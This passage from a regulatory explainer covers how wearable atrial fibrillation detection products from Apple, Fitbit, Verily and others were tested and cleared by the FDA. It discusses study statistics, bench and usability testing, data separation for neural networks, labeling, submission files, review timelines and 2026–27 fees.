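Apple's 2018 software would therefore have matched Fitbit's PPV in a group where 91% of people had AF. Probably fewer than 91% of Fitbit's group had AF, because AF often comes and goes, so some of the gap between the two products may be real. But nobody can calculate how much without knowing the share of Fitbit's patch wearers who had AF.

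The studies differ in other ways that affect PPV. Fitbit analyzed periods of stillness and sleep, when the pulse signal is cleanest, while Apple's software took readings a few times a day. The companies may also have used different rules for excluding people after the telehealth visit. Even a fair comparison of PPVs would not show how much AF each watch missed.

Apple reported that 56 of the 57 notified people (98.2%) had AF or another clinically relevant arrhythmia. Fitbit also reported 98.2%, but it counted only AF as correct, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

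Apple's own PPV also changed between analyses. It was 78.9% in the part of the Apple Heart Study that Apple submitted, and the finished study reported 84% for notifications, according to Aguilar and colleagues. The difference may be chance, since the first figure came from only 57 people and its confidence interval includes the second.

The FDA accepted a study that measured only PPV, as Apple's main result did. A PPV with a lower bound of 96.4%, together with the bench and usability tests, was enough for clearance, and the FDA did not need to rank the two products.

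### Apple's second version

In 2021 Apple replaced its algorithm with a neural network, which it had trained and tuned on more than three million pulse recordings from over 2,500 people. It held back part of this data until development was finished, to check that the network had not learned only the peculiarities of the rest. Apple then ran a new clinical study that differed from the first in almost every respect.

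Half of the participants were women, compared with about a fifth in 2018, and 54% were 65 or older. Participants could join without a prior notification, so Apple could measure sensitivity and specificity per person, which the 2018 design did not allow for the wider population.

The FDA accepted that the second version was non-inferior to the first, but the 510(k) summary on Innolitics omits the margin Apple allowed and the first version's sensitivity and specificity on the shared sensor data. For the first version, it lists only the PPVs from 2018. A competitor therefore cannot tell whether the second version, with 88.6% sensitivity and 99.3% specificity, improved on the first or lost a few points within the margin.

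The difference between the 88.6% and the 48% from 2018 also doesn't show that the new algorithm nearly doubled the detection rate, because the two studies enrolled different people. The 2018 participants had no diagnosis when they joined, and many probably had brief episodes. The 2021 study included people with diagnosed AF, some of whom may have been in AF for most of the study. If the first version had found only 48% of the cases in the 2021 data, Apple would probably have reported that the second version was better, not just non-inferior.

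This study had the more informative design, but it came after the FDA had created the device type. Apple sold the first version for three years before the FDA's public record included a person-level sensitivity for any version.

### AFib History and the missing person

The study for AFib History enrolled 413 people with intermittent or permanent AF, 62% of them aged 65 or older. The summary on Innolitics reports that 280 contributed to the main result but does not explain what happened to the other 133.

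The watch's estimate of burden was within five percentage points of the patch's for 260 people (92.9%) and off by more than ten for 12 people.

The later breakdown by the FDA gives the average difference at each level of burden:

| Weekly burden on the ECG patch | People | Average difference (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 175 | +1.51 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Up to 33% | 26 | +1.17 | 0.05 to 2.29 |
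| 33% to 95% | 6 | +2.06 | −1.28 to 5.40 |
| Above 95% | 72 | −0.86 | −1.52 to −0.20 |

The FDA called these differences negligible. The table leaves out one of the 280 people in the main result, whose estimate was probably 55 to 60 points too low. That error can be calculated either from the table or from a second breakdown, by whether people had undergone ablation, which also covers 279 people (243 without and 36 with).

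Multiplying each average by the number of people gives the sum of all the differences:

- Main result: 280 × 0.67 = 187.6
- By burden: (175 × 1.51) + (26 × 1.17) + (6 × 2.06) − (72 × 0.86) = 245.1
- By ablation: (243 × 0.76) + (36 × 1.68) = 245.2

The two breakdowns agree almost exactly, so they probably leave out the same person. If so, that person's difference is about 187.6 − 245.1 = −57.5 points, allowing for rounding in the published averages.

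The spread of the results provides a separate check. Apple set its limits two standard deviations either side of the average, so the standard deviation for all 280 people was (12.8 + 11.4) ÷ 4, or about 6.05 points. Combining the two ablation groups gives a standard deviation of about 4.9 for the other 279. Adding one person with a difference of −57.5, who is 58.4 points below the average of the others, gives:

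√[(278 × 4.89² + (279 ÷ 280) × 58.4²) ÷ 279] ≈ 6.0

This almost matches the published spread, but it is an inference from rounded figures. Neither Apple nor the FDA mentions such a person, and Apple could have corrected other data between the two analyses. However, a single large error accounts for the changes in both the average and the spread, and a set of small corrections would be unlikely to do that.

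If the inference is right, this person's watch underestimated their AF burden by more than half of the week's monitored time. An estimate cannot be lower than zero, so the patch must have recorded AF for at least 55% of the time, which puts the person in one of the bottom two rows of the table. In the 33% to 95% group, one more person with this result would change the average from +2.06 to about −6.4, making it hard to call the differences negligible. In the group above 95%, it would change the average from −0.86 to about −1.6.

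One such case in 280 may be acceptable for a feature whose indications say it does not replace medical monitoring, but a doctor would want to know that it can happen.

Of the 279 people in the breakdown, 247 either had no AF that week or were in AF more than 95% of the time. The share of estimates within five percentage points of the patch's measurement therefore mostly reflects people who were in AF almost none or almost all of the time.

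Apple's results were also worse for people who had undergone ablation. Their limits of agreement were −12.0 and +15.4 points, and the upper limit exceeded Apple's preset maximum of 15 points. The FDA suggested that the difference could be due to the small size of the group, 36 people, or to ablation itself, which can reduce the natural variation between heartbeats that the software relies on. The confidence interval for the upper limit runs from 11.1 to 19.1, so the data fit either explanation. The FDA granted the original clearance based on the main result.

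### Verily's watch and the 15-minute interval

Of the products with public results, Verily's Study Watch comes closest to continuous monitoring. Every 15 minutes, its software analyzes all the pulse data from the previous 15 minutes, whereas Apple's 2018 software analyzed about seven separate minutes a day. When Verily's software detects an irregular pulse, the watch prompts the wearer to record a 45-second ECG, which a clinician reviews through a website.

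The watch is available only by prescription, and the FDA cleared it under 21 CFR 870.2920, an older regulation for devices that transmit ECGs, rather than the one for consumer pulse software. The FDA had cleared an earlier version of the pulse monitor for use only in healthcare facilities, and Verily ran the home study so that patients could use the new version anywhere. Participants, all diagnosed with intermittent AF, wore the watch for up to 14 days along with an iRhythm patch as the reference.

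| Setting | Sensitivity per interval | Specificity per interval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, in the clinic | 85% | 96% |
| New version, in the clinic | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| New version, at home | 96.1% | 98.1% |

According to Innolitics, the home results exceeded the thresholds Verily had set "for continuous monitoring," but the summary does not give those thresholds. The new version did slightly worse at home than in the clinic, as expected when people move around and nobody checks the strap. Its home results were still better than the earlier version's clinic results, which made the comparison with the predicate easy.

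At a specificity of 98.1%, a wearer with no AF would have an average of 1.8 false intervals a day if the signal were readable in all 96 daily intervals. The summary does not give the number of irregular intervals needed to prompt the user, or the number of intervals the software discarded because of a poor signal. A false prompt does little harm here because the next step is a short ECG that a clinician reads. The same error rate would be a much bigger problem in an over-the-counter product that told users they might have AF.

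Verily's reference has another weakness. Verily trained its algorithm on thousands of technician-labeled ECG recordings from iRhythm's devices, and used iRhythm's patch as the reference in the test. If those labels contain a systematic error, the algorithm may have learned it, and the test would count the error as correct. A reference from a different manufacturer, read by different people, would have avoided this.

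### The ECG app as a contrast

Evidence is simpler to collect when the user starts each recording, as with Apple's ECG app, which gives one result per 30-second trace. A company can ask people with and without AF to use the app, record a standard ECG at the same time, and compare the results. It doesn't have to wait for notifications or have participants wear ECG patches for weeks.

In its letter classifying the app, the FDA (2018) also required the company to show that users can obtain an ECG good enough to display and analyze. Companies must report sensitivity for this type of software, so a study like Fitbit's that reported only PPV would not be enough. They must also test the software on recordings that experts have already labeled, a requirement with no equivalent in the pulse regulation. Large collections of labeled ECGs exist, but collections of pulse signals with a simultaneous ECG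 are harder to find.

The app's indications for use limit Apple's claim in ways that the pulse feature's do not. The app identifies AF or normal rhythm only "on a classifiable waveform," so Apple makes no claim about recordings the app cannot classify. Apple also does not recommend the app for people with other known arrhythmias, who are the most likely to receive a false result from either product. The pulse feature's indications exclude people with diagnosed AF, but not people with frequent premature beats.

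The easier study supports a narrower claim, because it covers only the recordings that people choose to make.

### Clearances announced in 2026

Companies often announce a clearance before buyers can find the study behind it. On October 17, 2026, the medical technology company Masimo announced that the FDA had cleared AF detection for its Radius VSM, a wearable monitor that continuously analyzes the pulse. EconoTimes' *Masimo Says FDA Cleared AFib Detection for Radius VSM Monitor* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 100%, based on ECG strips that three clinicians reviewed. The announcement did not include the study size or confidence intervals. The FDA's database lists a June 4 decision on the monitor, but the entry does not describe the AF feature.

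A specificity of 100% is hard to interpret without the study size. If Masimo tested 50 people without AF and got no false positives, the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 93%, which would allow up to about 70 false alerts per 1,000 people without AF. With 500 people, the interval extends down to about 99%, which would allow up to about eight. It also matters whether Masimo counted people or ECG strips, because 500 strips from ten people would be much weaker evidence than strips from 500 people.

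Masimo intends the alert to help clinicians decide whether a patient needs an ECG, so a trained person sees each result before anyone acts on it, which lowers the harm from a false alert. But hospital staff who receive many false alerts may start to ignore them, and a hospital choosing a monitor needs to know how many patients were tested to estimate how often false alerts would occur.

PulseAI (2026), a Belfast company, announced on November 5 that the FDA had cleared its AI model for analyzing arrhythmias on wearables. To compare the model's accuracy with other products', a buyer would need the number of people tested, the unit PulseAI counted and the share of recordings the model could not classify.

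## Testing the signal, the software and the user, and writing the label

The clinical study covers only one of the five special controls for pulse software. For the other four, a company has to show that its device can recognize a usable signal, that its code works as intended and that ordinary people understand the output, and then write the label. Much of this work comes before the clinical study, because a company that changes its sensor, algorithm or messages afterwards may have to repeat it.

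### Bench tests of the pulse signal

A pulse sensor can go wrong in two ways when the wearer moves or has cold hands. It can fail to get a reading, or it can get a bad one that looks like an irregular rhythm. In 2018 Apple tested its notification feature under several difficult conditions, using an ECG device that the FDA had already cleared for clinical use as the comparison. Innolitics reproduces the FDA's list of the tests:

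| Condition | People | Readings | Readings per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riding in a car (vibration) | 44 | 1,434 | 33 |
| Deliberate hand and finger movements | 20 | 246 | 12 |
| Low blood flow | 102 | 2,461 | 24 |
| Hand tremors | 143 | 936 | 7 |
| Different skin tones | 1,124 | 1.3 million | About 1,160 |
| Deep breathing | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Apple looked for anything that would cause "systematic" false readings in a particular person or situation. This made sense because the notification rule screens out occasional errors but not errors that recur all day. For example, a permanent tremor could produce all five irregular readings in someone without atrial fibrillation (AF).

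Deep breathing is on the list because a healthy heart speeds up as a person breathes in and slows down as they breathe out. During one slow breath, a healthy person's gaps between beats might be 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 seconds. A person in AF might have gaps of 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 seconds. The average and the spread are identical, and only the order differs. An algorithm that measured only the spread would flag both people or neither.

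The FDA published a result only for skin tone. It reported no clinically relevant difference between people with very light skin (type I of six on the Fitzpatrick scale) and people with very dark skin (type VI). This bench test probably mattered a good deal to the decision, since Apple's clinical study had only seven Black participants. But the FDA does not give the number of people tested with each skin type. It also does not give the share of readings the watch discarded for each type, where a difference would be most likely to appear.

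For the other conditions, the FDA wrote only that the tests showed acceptable performance, so a competitor can learn which conditions to test but not how well its software must perform. Some of the samples were also small. If none of the 20 people who moved their hands had a false irregular reading, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the share of wearers who would have one is about 17%. The same result in the 143 people with tremors would give an upper limit of about 2.5%.

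According to Fitbit's summary on Innolitics, the company first checked that the watch could acquire a signal, then exposed it to conditions known to disturb the signal, and then measured the accuracy of the data it passes to the algorithm. Fitbit tested the algorithm separately to confirm that it accepts good data, rejects bad data and correctly analyzes what it accepts.

Fitbit repeated the watch tests on every model it wanted to include. The same algorithm runs on Fitbit's servers for all of them, but the sensors differ. Suppose one model measures the light 100 times a second and another 25 times. Without further processing, the first can place a pulse to the nearest 10 milliseconds and the second only to the nearest 40, so a steady pulse looks less steady on the second. Results from one model are therefore weak evidence about another, and a company that wants its claim to cover "compatible"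 watches in general has to test each one.

### Scoring ECG software on shared recordings

The consumer ECG regulation also requires a test on recordings that experts have already labeled, which Innolitics' *QDA · Electrocardiograph Software For Over-The-Counter Use* calls a "previously adjudicated data set." There are public recordings for this purpose, with every beat labeled.

The usual method comes from an American standard called EC57, published by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). AAMI (2012) is the current edition, which the association reaffirmed in 2020. Moody, in *Evaluating ECG Analyzers*, explains how the method works under the 1998 edition and a companion standard for portable ECG equipment. Both required five databases:

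| Database | Recordings | Length of each | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Heart Association | 80 | 35 minutes | Arrhythmias of the lower chambers |
| MIT–Beth Israel Hospital | 48 | 30 minutes | Arrhythmias in general |
| European ST-T | 90 | 2 hours | Signs of poor blood supply to the heart |
| Noise Stress Test | 12 | 30 minutes | ECGs with added noise |
| Creighton University | 35 | 8 minutes | Sustained arrhythmias of the lower chambers |

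The company runs its software on each recording, and the software writes a file with the time and type of every beat. A free program then compares this file with the experts' labels. It ignores the first five minutes, which the software may use to adjust to the patient, and counts a beat as found if the software's time is within 150 milliseconds of the experts' time. The company has to disclose how it produces the file, so that an outsider can repeat the test without seeing the algorithm.

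Here is an invented stretch of a recording. N is a normal beat and V is a premature beat from the lower chambers:

| Experts | Software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 301.00 s, N | 301.02 s, N | Correct |
| 301.80 s, N | 301.83 s, N | Correct |
| 302.25 s, V | 302.30 s, V | Correct |
| 303.40 s, N | 303.60 s, N | Too far apart: one missed beat and one false beat |
| 304.00 s, V | 304.02 s, N | Beat found, wrong type |
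| 305.00 s, N | 305.01 s, N | Correct |
| No beat | 305.60 s, V | False beat |

The experts marked six beats and the software found five of them, for a sensitivity of 83%. The software reported seven beats, of which five were real, so its positive predictive value (PPV), which the standard calls "positive predictivity," is 71%. For premature beats alone, both figures are 50%, because the software recognized one of the two real ones and falsely reported another.

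Errors in detecting single beats matter for AF because AF software depends on the gaps between beats. If the true gap is one second and the software inserts a false beat, it may record gaps of 0.4 and 0.6 seconds. If it misses a beat, it records a gap of two seconds. A few such errors make a regular rhythm look irregular.

Beat scores don't show whether the software detects AF. A company that claims AF detection also has to mark the start and end of each episode, and the evaluator compares episodes. Only one of the five databases covers arrhythmias in general, so the company needs more recordings to test its main claim adequately.

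The noise database is a useful model for other tests. Its makers recorded noise from active volunteers, with electrodes placed on the limbs so that the heart's signal did not show. They then added measured amounts of this noise to clean ECGs, alternating two noisy minutes with two clean ones. Running the software on the clean and noisy versions of the same recording shows how many errors the noise causes. The company must report the results, but the standard Moody describes does not set a minimum level of performance. This method would work less well for pulse signals. Moody acknowledges that not all noise simply adds to the signal, and movement also shifts a watch against the skin, which changes the pulse signal itself.

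Because the recordings are public, developers can adjust an algorithm until it does well on them, perhaps without intending to. Moody, who helped build most of the databases and design the scoring, warns that results from them are a risky guide to performance in practice, especially when developers also trained the algorithm on the same recordings.

IEC 60601-2-47, the international standard for portable ECG systems, sets minimum performance requirements for systems that analyze the ECG automatically (IEC, 2012). But it excludes equipment that does not record and analyze continuously, so it does not cover an app that records for 30 seconds when the user asks.

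A successor, IEC 80601-2-86, would close that gap. *The New ISO/IEC Standard for Automated ECG Interpretation* (2021), written by two employees of ECG manufacturers, explains that the new standard will combine three international ECG standards with EC57 and two other American ones. It will apply algorithm tests based on the algorithm's purpose, whereas the older standards applied them based on the type of equipment. It sets no pass mark for accuracy, because the accuracy needed depends on the intended use. According to the paper, the new standard will rely largely on the old databases because better test recordings did not exist.

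The successor was still a draft in late 2026, when CENELEC's *prEN IEC 80601-2-86* (2026) listed a public comment period from July 18 to September 16. The draft covers watches that record an ECG but not heart monitors that use only an optical sensor (IEC, 2026). Makers of pulse software will therefore still have no equivalent standard, although they can apply the scoring rules to their own recordings.

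### Keeping training data and test data apart

Many current products use neural networks, which learn to recognize AF from labeled examples. Innolitics reproduces Apple's account of how it divided the three million pulse recordings behind its second notification feature and AFib History into four sets, each with a similar mix of rhythms and people:

| Set | Use |
|---|---|
| Training | The network learned from these recordings |
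| Validation | Apple decided when to stop training and where to put the threshold |
| Test | Apple checked the network at regular intervals during development |
| Sequestration | Apple checked the finished network once development was over |

The last one is needed in addition to the test set because each time developers look at a test result and then change the network, the test set influences the product. Suppose a company has ten versions of its software, all with a true sensitivity of 90%, and tries each on 200 recordings of AF. Chance will spread the results by about two points either way. If the errors of the ten versions are unrelated, the best of them will score about 93% on average. If the company picks that version and reports 93%, the figure will fall back to 90% on new recordings. Real versions share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but developers may try far more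 than ten versions.

Locking the model removes this advantage. Apple stopped changing the network before it used the sequestered recordings, so their result could not affect any choice. If a company adjusts the network after seeing the result of such a test, the sequestered set becomes another test set, and the company needs new data.

Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into training. The most common form in this field comes from dividing the data by recording instead of by person. Apple's collection averages about 1,200 recordings per person. If a company randomly assigned one recording in ten to the final test, nearly every person would appear in both sets, with about 1,080 recordings for training and 120 for the test. The network would learn in training that one person's distinctive pattern of premature beats is not AF, and would then easily classify that person's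 test recordings. The test would show a higher specificity than the network could achieve in people it was not trained on. Apple does not say in the summary whether it divided its data by person, but the similar mix of people in each set suggests that it did.

Leakage can also be less obvious. A company might choose its threshold after seeing the clinical results, or use them to decide which recordings are too noisy to count. In both cases, the final data have helped shape the product they are supposed to test.

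Even perfect separation has a limit, because the sequestered recordings came from the same studies as the training data. They can show that the network has memorized its examples, but not that it will fail on a different group of people. Apple published results for single readings from both its development data and its later clinical study:

| Product | Sensitivity, development | Sensitivity, clinical | Specificity, development | Specificity, clinical |
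|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFib History | 97% | 92.6% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Notification feature | 79.6% | 85.5% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

False positives per 1,000 normal readings rose from 10 to 12 for AFib History and from 1 to 4 for notifications. Sensitivity fell for one product and rose for the other, although both use the same network. A network that had only memorized its training data would normally lose sensitivity at both thresholds, so the clinical participants probably had a different mix of AF patterns. A company that planned its clinical study around the 97% would have overestimated sensitivity by about four points.

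The two groups also differed in racial makeup. Black participants made up 18% of the group Apple used to develop the algorithm but only 7.5% (31 of 413) of the clinical group it used to test the burden estimate.

### What the software file contains

Apple and Fitbit both followed 2005 FDA guidance for the software documentation that the second special control requires. That guidance had companies classify their software by "level of concern," and both companies rated theirs as moderate.

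The FDA replaced that guidance in June 2023. Companies now submit either basic or enhanced documentation, and need the enhanced kind if a software failure could pose a probable risk of death or serious injury before any safeguards apply. Notification software would probably need only basic documentation, but the company has to justify that level because a missed case of AF can delay treatment that prevents strokes. Both levels include a description of the software, its requirements, a diagram of its parts, a hazard analysis, test results, a version history and a list of known, unfixed bugs. Enhanced documentation adds the detailed design and fuller records of tests on the individual parts.

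A hazard analysis traces a fault to a possible harm and then to a safeguard. For example, some software, like Fitbit's, analyzes the pulse on a server. If the phone stops sending data, the user gets no notification and may assume that everything is fine. The safeguard could be a message that the app has received no data for two days. The company would add this message to the requirements and test it by cutting the connection. A reviewer should be able to follow each hazard through the file to a test that the software passed.

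Since March 2023, federal law has required the maker of a device that contains software and can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after sale. The maker must also have processes for keeping the device secure, including by issuing updates, and provide a list of all its software components, including open-source ones. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, updated in June 2025, also recommends analyzing how an attacker might get in and running tests that try to do so. The risk depends on the design, because an attacker who gets into the server could suppress or trigger notifications for every user, not just the wearer of one watch.

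The FDA published a separate draft guidance for software that uses AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025. According to an FDA notice, the final version should explain what to include in a submission and how to manage the software from design through maintenance. In the draft, the agency asks how the company collected and labeled its data, how it kept test data independent of training data, how the model works, how the model performs in different groups of people and how the company will watch for declining performance after sale. Apple had already reported much of this for AFib History in 2022.

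The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software was probably still not final in late 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on October 2 that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027. Being on that list doesn't guarantee a date, since the draft was on the fiscal 2024 list and the FDA moved it to the next year's after missing the deadline (King & Spalding, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, 2025). A separate FDA guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final but covers only planned changes to AI software. A company can use the January 2025 draft as a guide to what reviewers are likely to ask, but the FDA cannot enforce it.

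### Testing whether people understand it

Apple's usability study had 37 participants. Sixteen worried about heart rhythm problems and wanted to monitor them, and the other 21 had no such concern but might try the app out of curiosity. Both groups included people with and without experience of iPhones and Apple Watches. According to Innolitics, the participants set up the app in a simulated home, waited about an hour so that they could forget some of what they had read, and then had a test session of about half an hour.

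Apple reported two results, each addressing a danger the FDA had identified. In the first, 36 of 37 people gave answers showing that getting no notification would not affect their medical decisions. In the second, all 35 people counted received a notification and indicated that they would not cut back on care if they had acute symptoms. Apple does not explain why it left two people out of the second result or what the one person in the first misunderstood.

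Fitbit tested a simulated version of its app on 30 people, 15 with an active interest in AF and 15 with a passive one. In a separate test with 33 participants, Fitbit concluded that people could tell whether the app was meant for them. Its summary on Innolitics doesn't include how many answers were wrong or how many participants should have answered no.

Samples of this size are normal. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 people from each distinct user group, which is what Fitbit had. The purpose is to find mistakes and understand their causes, and a small sample does that well when a mistake is common. The chance that at least one participant makes a given mistake is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of users who would make it and n is the number of participants:

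| Share of users who make the mistake | 15 people | 30 people | 37 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | More than 99% | More than 99% |
| 10% | 79% | 96% | 98% |
| 5% | 54% | 79% | 85% |
| 1% | 14% | 26% | 31% |

A study with 37 people will therefore almost certainly expose a badly worded screen, but will probably miss a misunderstanding that affects one user in a hundred, or 10,000 in every million. With 36 correct answers out of 37, the upper confidence limit for the share of users who would get it wrong is 14%, and with 35 out of 35 it is 10%.

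The studies also test people an hour after they read the instructions, and measure what they say they would do. A real notification may arrive two years later, and a person with chest pain at night may not act as they predicted in a calm room. Apple and Fitbit could have tested memory after a few weeks at little cost.

*Leveraging Apple Watch for Cardiovascular Care*, a guide for doctors by O'Quinn, Desai and colleagues that Apple funded, lists common misperceptions among patients, including that every notification means AF and that the watch will detect every episode. Apple's label had warned against both since 2018. The guide is some evidence that misunderstandings persist despite the usability study's good result, but it doesn't say how many patients hold these beliefs, so it can't show that the study was wrong.

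AFib History deserved the closest study because a falling AFib percentage might lead a user to stop taking a blood thinner. But in its public summary, Apple reports only that repeated rounds of testing found the product safe and effective, without giving the number of participants or the results.

### The five required parts of the label

The FDA listed five required contents for the label in its 2018 letter, and most of them depend on the earlier tests.

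The label must first name the hardware and operating system. A company should list only the models on which it has checked the signal. When Apple submitted AFib History, it listed the Apple Watch Series 4, Series 5 and SE with watchOS 9 or later, although the notification feature also ran on the Series 3. O'Quinn and colleagues now give the range as Series 4 or later, so Apple has evidently added newer watches.

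The label must also describe situations in which the device may not perform as expected. Apple lists movement, dark tattoos on the wrist, cold that reduces blood flow to the skin, and strong electromagnetic fields such as those of metal detectors. Movement and poor blood flow match conditions in its bench tests. Apple left dark skin off the list based on the test of 1,124 people.

The summary of clinical testing is the part that can most easily mislead. A line such as "79% of notifications were correct" would be true of Apple's 2018 study and would give buyers the wrong idea, because everyone in that study had already received one notification. A fairer summary would be:

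> We tested 226 people who had already received a notification. Of these, 57 received another notification while wearing an ECG patch, and 45 of those 57 had AF at the time. We did not test people who had never received a notification, so we do not know how often the watch misses AF in them.

The fourth requirement is a description of what the device measures and reports. For AFib History this includes how much data a percentage needs. According to O'Quinn and colleagues, the user has to wear the watch for at least 12 hours a day on five days a week, which yields at least 70 one-minute readings. Those readings cover 70 of the week's 10,080 minutes. If someone spent half the week in AF and the readings fell at random, chance alone could move the estimate by about 12 percentage points either way:

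1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 70) = 0.117

The error would be smaller for someone whose episodes last for days, since readings spread over the week would track them closely. Apple also shows users an estimate for each day of the week and for each four-hour part of the day, based on the past 42 days. Its public summary gives accuracy results only for the weekly figure, so the label should not imply that the other estimates are equally reliable.

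Last, the label must explain how to interpret the results. Apple tells users that a notification is a potential finding for a medical professional to review, and that they should not change their medication without talking to a doctor. The usability study has to test this text, and a company that rewrites it afterward no longer knows whether people understand it.

The label also has to agree with the rest of the file. According to the checklist in AliveCor's *510(k) Premarket Notification for the Kardia Band System* (2017), a submission for an ECG product, the indications for use on the label had to be identical to those on the FDA's form and in the public summary. The label also had to address any risks that a special control assigns to labeling, or the company had to justify another approach. The FDA wrote in Apple's decision summary that the label satisfies 21 CFR 801.109, the rule for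 prescription devices. That is probably a mistake, because the agency's letter classes the feature as an over-the-counter device, so the reference should not be copied.

A good limitation statement tells users what the device does not do, what that means for them and what to do about it. Apple's 2018 list of limitations included a warning that the feature "is not constantly looking for AFib." For an imaginary product with the same notification rule and a reading every two hours, a company could write:

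> This app checks your pulse for about one minute every two hours, and only when your wrist is still. It cannot alert you to AF that lasts less than about an hour, and it may miss longer episodes. You can have AF and never get an alert. If you have chest pain, faint or feel very unwell, call emergency services, whatever the app shows. Do not stop or change any medicine because of this app without talking to your doctor.

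The numbers make this statement more useful than a general warning that the feature "may not detect all instances," because users can judge how much of the day the app leaves unchecked. The company should show the statement when the user turns the feature on and include it in the usability study. If a participant still says that no alert means no AF, the wording is flawed.

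## Submitting the file, answering the FDA and changing the product later

Even after finishing its tests and label, a company can spend more than a year getting its product through the FDA. AliveCor, which makes small ECG recorders, first filed in early 2016 for its Kardia Band, an Apple Watch strap that records an ECG when the wearer presses a thumb on its electrode. By February 3, 2017, the FDA had found the band not substantially equivalent to its predicate. AliveCor met with the agency in April, filed again in June, answered a list of questions in October and announced the clearance at the end of November. The second file, which the FDA later released with much of the text blacked out, is a useful public example of what a company sends.

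### Asking the FDA before filing

A company can ask the FDA questions before it files, or before it starts its study, by sending a "Pre-Submission" that describes the product and the planned tests and lists its questions. The agency answers in writing and, if the company wants, in a meeting. This is free but usually takes two to three months, so it helps most before enrollment starts. The answer does not guarantee clearance, because the reviewers have not yet seen any results.

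The FDA can give a more useful answer if the company proposes something specific:

| Vague question | Better question |
|---|---|
| Is our predicate suitable? | Our software reports AF burden and the predicate sends notifications. Does this raise different questions of safety or effectiveness? |
| Is our study large enough? | Does the FDA agree that a lower confidence bound above 80% for sensitivity per person supports the claim below? |
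| Can we enroll people with known AF? | We plan to enroll 140 people with known AF, at least half of it intermittent. Can their results support a claim for people without a diagnosis? |
| What do we need for future updates? | We want to retrain the algorithm every year. Is the attached test plan specific enough to clear with the device? |

After a rejection, a company can also ask for a meeting about the problems the FDA found. AliveCor sent three people to its meeting on April 13, 2017, and the FDA sent eight. The FDA blacked out the meeting notes, but AliveCor had to put them in its new file, along with a 61-page response to the rejection. In its checklist for new files, the FDA asked companies to show where they had dealt with earlier feedback.

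### What a full file contains

AliveCor's second file has 22 sections and 11 appendices. The page numbers in its checklist give the length of most parts:

| Part | Pages |
|---|---|
| Main document: indications, device description, comparison with the predicate, summaries of the tests | 121 |
| Earlier correspondence with the FDA | 97 |
| Labeling | 47 |
| Safety of materials that touch the skin | 58 |
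| Software | 164 |
| Electrical safety and interference | 229 |
| Bench tests | 190 |
| Usability study | 21 |

These parts total 927 pages, and the file also includes a clinical report, engineering drawings and forms for seven technical standards. The longest appendix covers electrical safety because AliveCor was selling hardware. A company that sells only software for someone else's watch can leave out the materials tests and most of the electrical safety material.

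AliveCor gave a reason why each difference between its band and the predicate, a handheld recorder, raised no new question of safety or effectiveness. The recorder picks up the ECG from the fingers of both hands, while the band uses one wrist and the opposite thumb. For this difference, AliveCor cited its noise filter and its bench, usability and clinical tests of the new position. Unlike the recorder, the watch does not display the ECG during recording. AliveCor called the live display an "aesthetic feature" and cited its usability study.

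The chief executive signed a statement that everything in the file was truthful and that it omitted no material fact.

AliveCor submitted its file as one paper copy and one CD. Since October 2023 the FDA has required most 510(k)s to use eSTAR, an interactive electronic template that prompts for each item and flags missing answers. The agency extended the requirement to De Novo requests in October 2025.

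### From the acceptance check to the decision

When AliveCor filed, the FDA first checked the file against a list of 39 items and could refuse to accept it. Reviewers checked whether the items were present and assessed their quality later. For each completed test, for example, the company had to supply a full report, including the pass/fail criteria it had set before the test. The FDA has replaced this check with a technical screening for eSTAR files, which takes up to 15 days.

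In the substantive review, a lead reviewer and specialists, such as a statistician and a software engineer, judge the evidence. By about day 60, they either settle the remaining points with the company informally or send a formal request for additional information, which stops the FDA's review clock. The company then has 180 days to answer every question. If it misses that deadline, the FDA treats the file as withdrawn, and the company must file and pay again.

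AliveCor's dates show how the clock works, assuming that the FDA received the file on the day AliveCor dated it:

| Event | Date in 2017 | Days on the FDA's clock |
|---|---|---|
| AliveCor files | June 16 | 0 |
| FDA requests more information | August 8 | 53 |
| AliveCor answers | October 11 | 53 |
| FDA's 90-day goal falls due | November 17 | 90 |

The goal allows 90 days, but the due date falls 154 days after filing because AliveCor took 64 days to answer.

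RAPath's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA VI)* lists the current review goals as 90 days for a standard 510(k), 30 days for a "special" 510(k) (a faster route for certain changes to a company's own device) and 150 days for a De Novo request. It describes them as calendar days, but the FDA does not count the time it spends waiting for a company's answers. The 150-day goal is also longer than the 120 days that the law allows for a De Novo decision. Companies should plan around calendar time, which varies widely:

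| Product | Route | Received | Decision | Calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple notifications | De Novo | August 9, 2018 | September 11, 2018 | 33 |
| Apple AFib History | 510(k) | December 20, 2021 | June 3, 2022 | 165 |
| Apple notifications with a change plan | 510(k) | April 25, 2023 | July 21, 2023 | 87 |

The AFib History dates come from the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2022). If the agency met its 90-day goal, the file spent at least 75 of the 165 days on hold.

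The FDA was probably able to decide on Apple's request in 33 days in 2018 because it had worked with the company during development. The reviewers may already have known the study's design and planned analysis, and they had recent experience with a similar product. Erdit Gremi, the lead reviewer for Apple's request according to the FDA, had attended the April 2017 meeting with AliveCor. A small company filing its first product is unlikely to get a decision this quickly.

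The FDA ends its review with a decision letter. If it finds the device not substantially equivalent, the company can file again with new data, as AliveCor did.

### Fees

The fees for October 2026 to September 2027 are in the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*:

| Fee | Standard | Small business |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo request | $191,020 | $47,755 |
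| Written FDA opinion on how it would classify a product | $8,596 | $4,298 |
| Annual registration of each establishment | $13,785 | Same, unless the FDA waives it for hardship |

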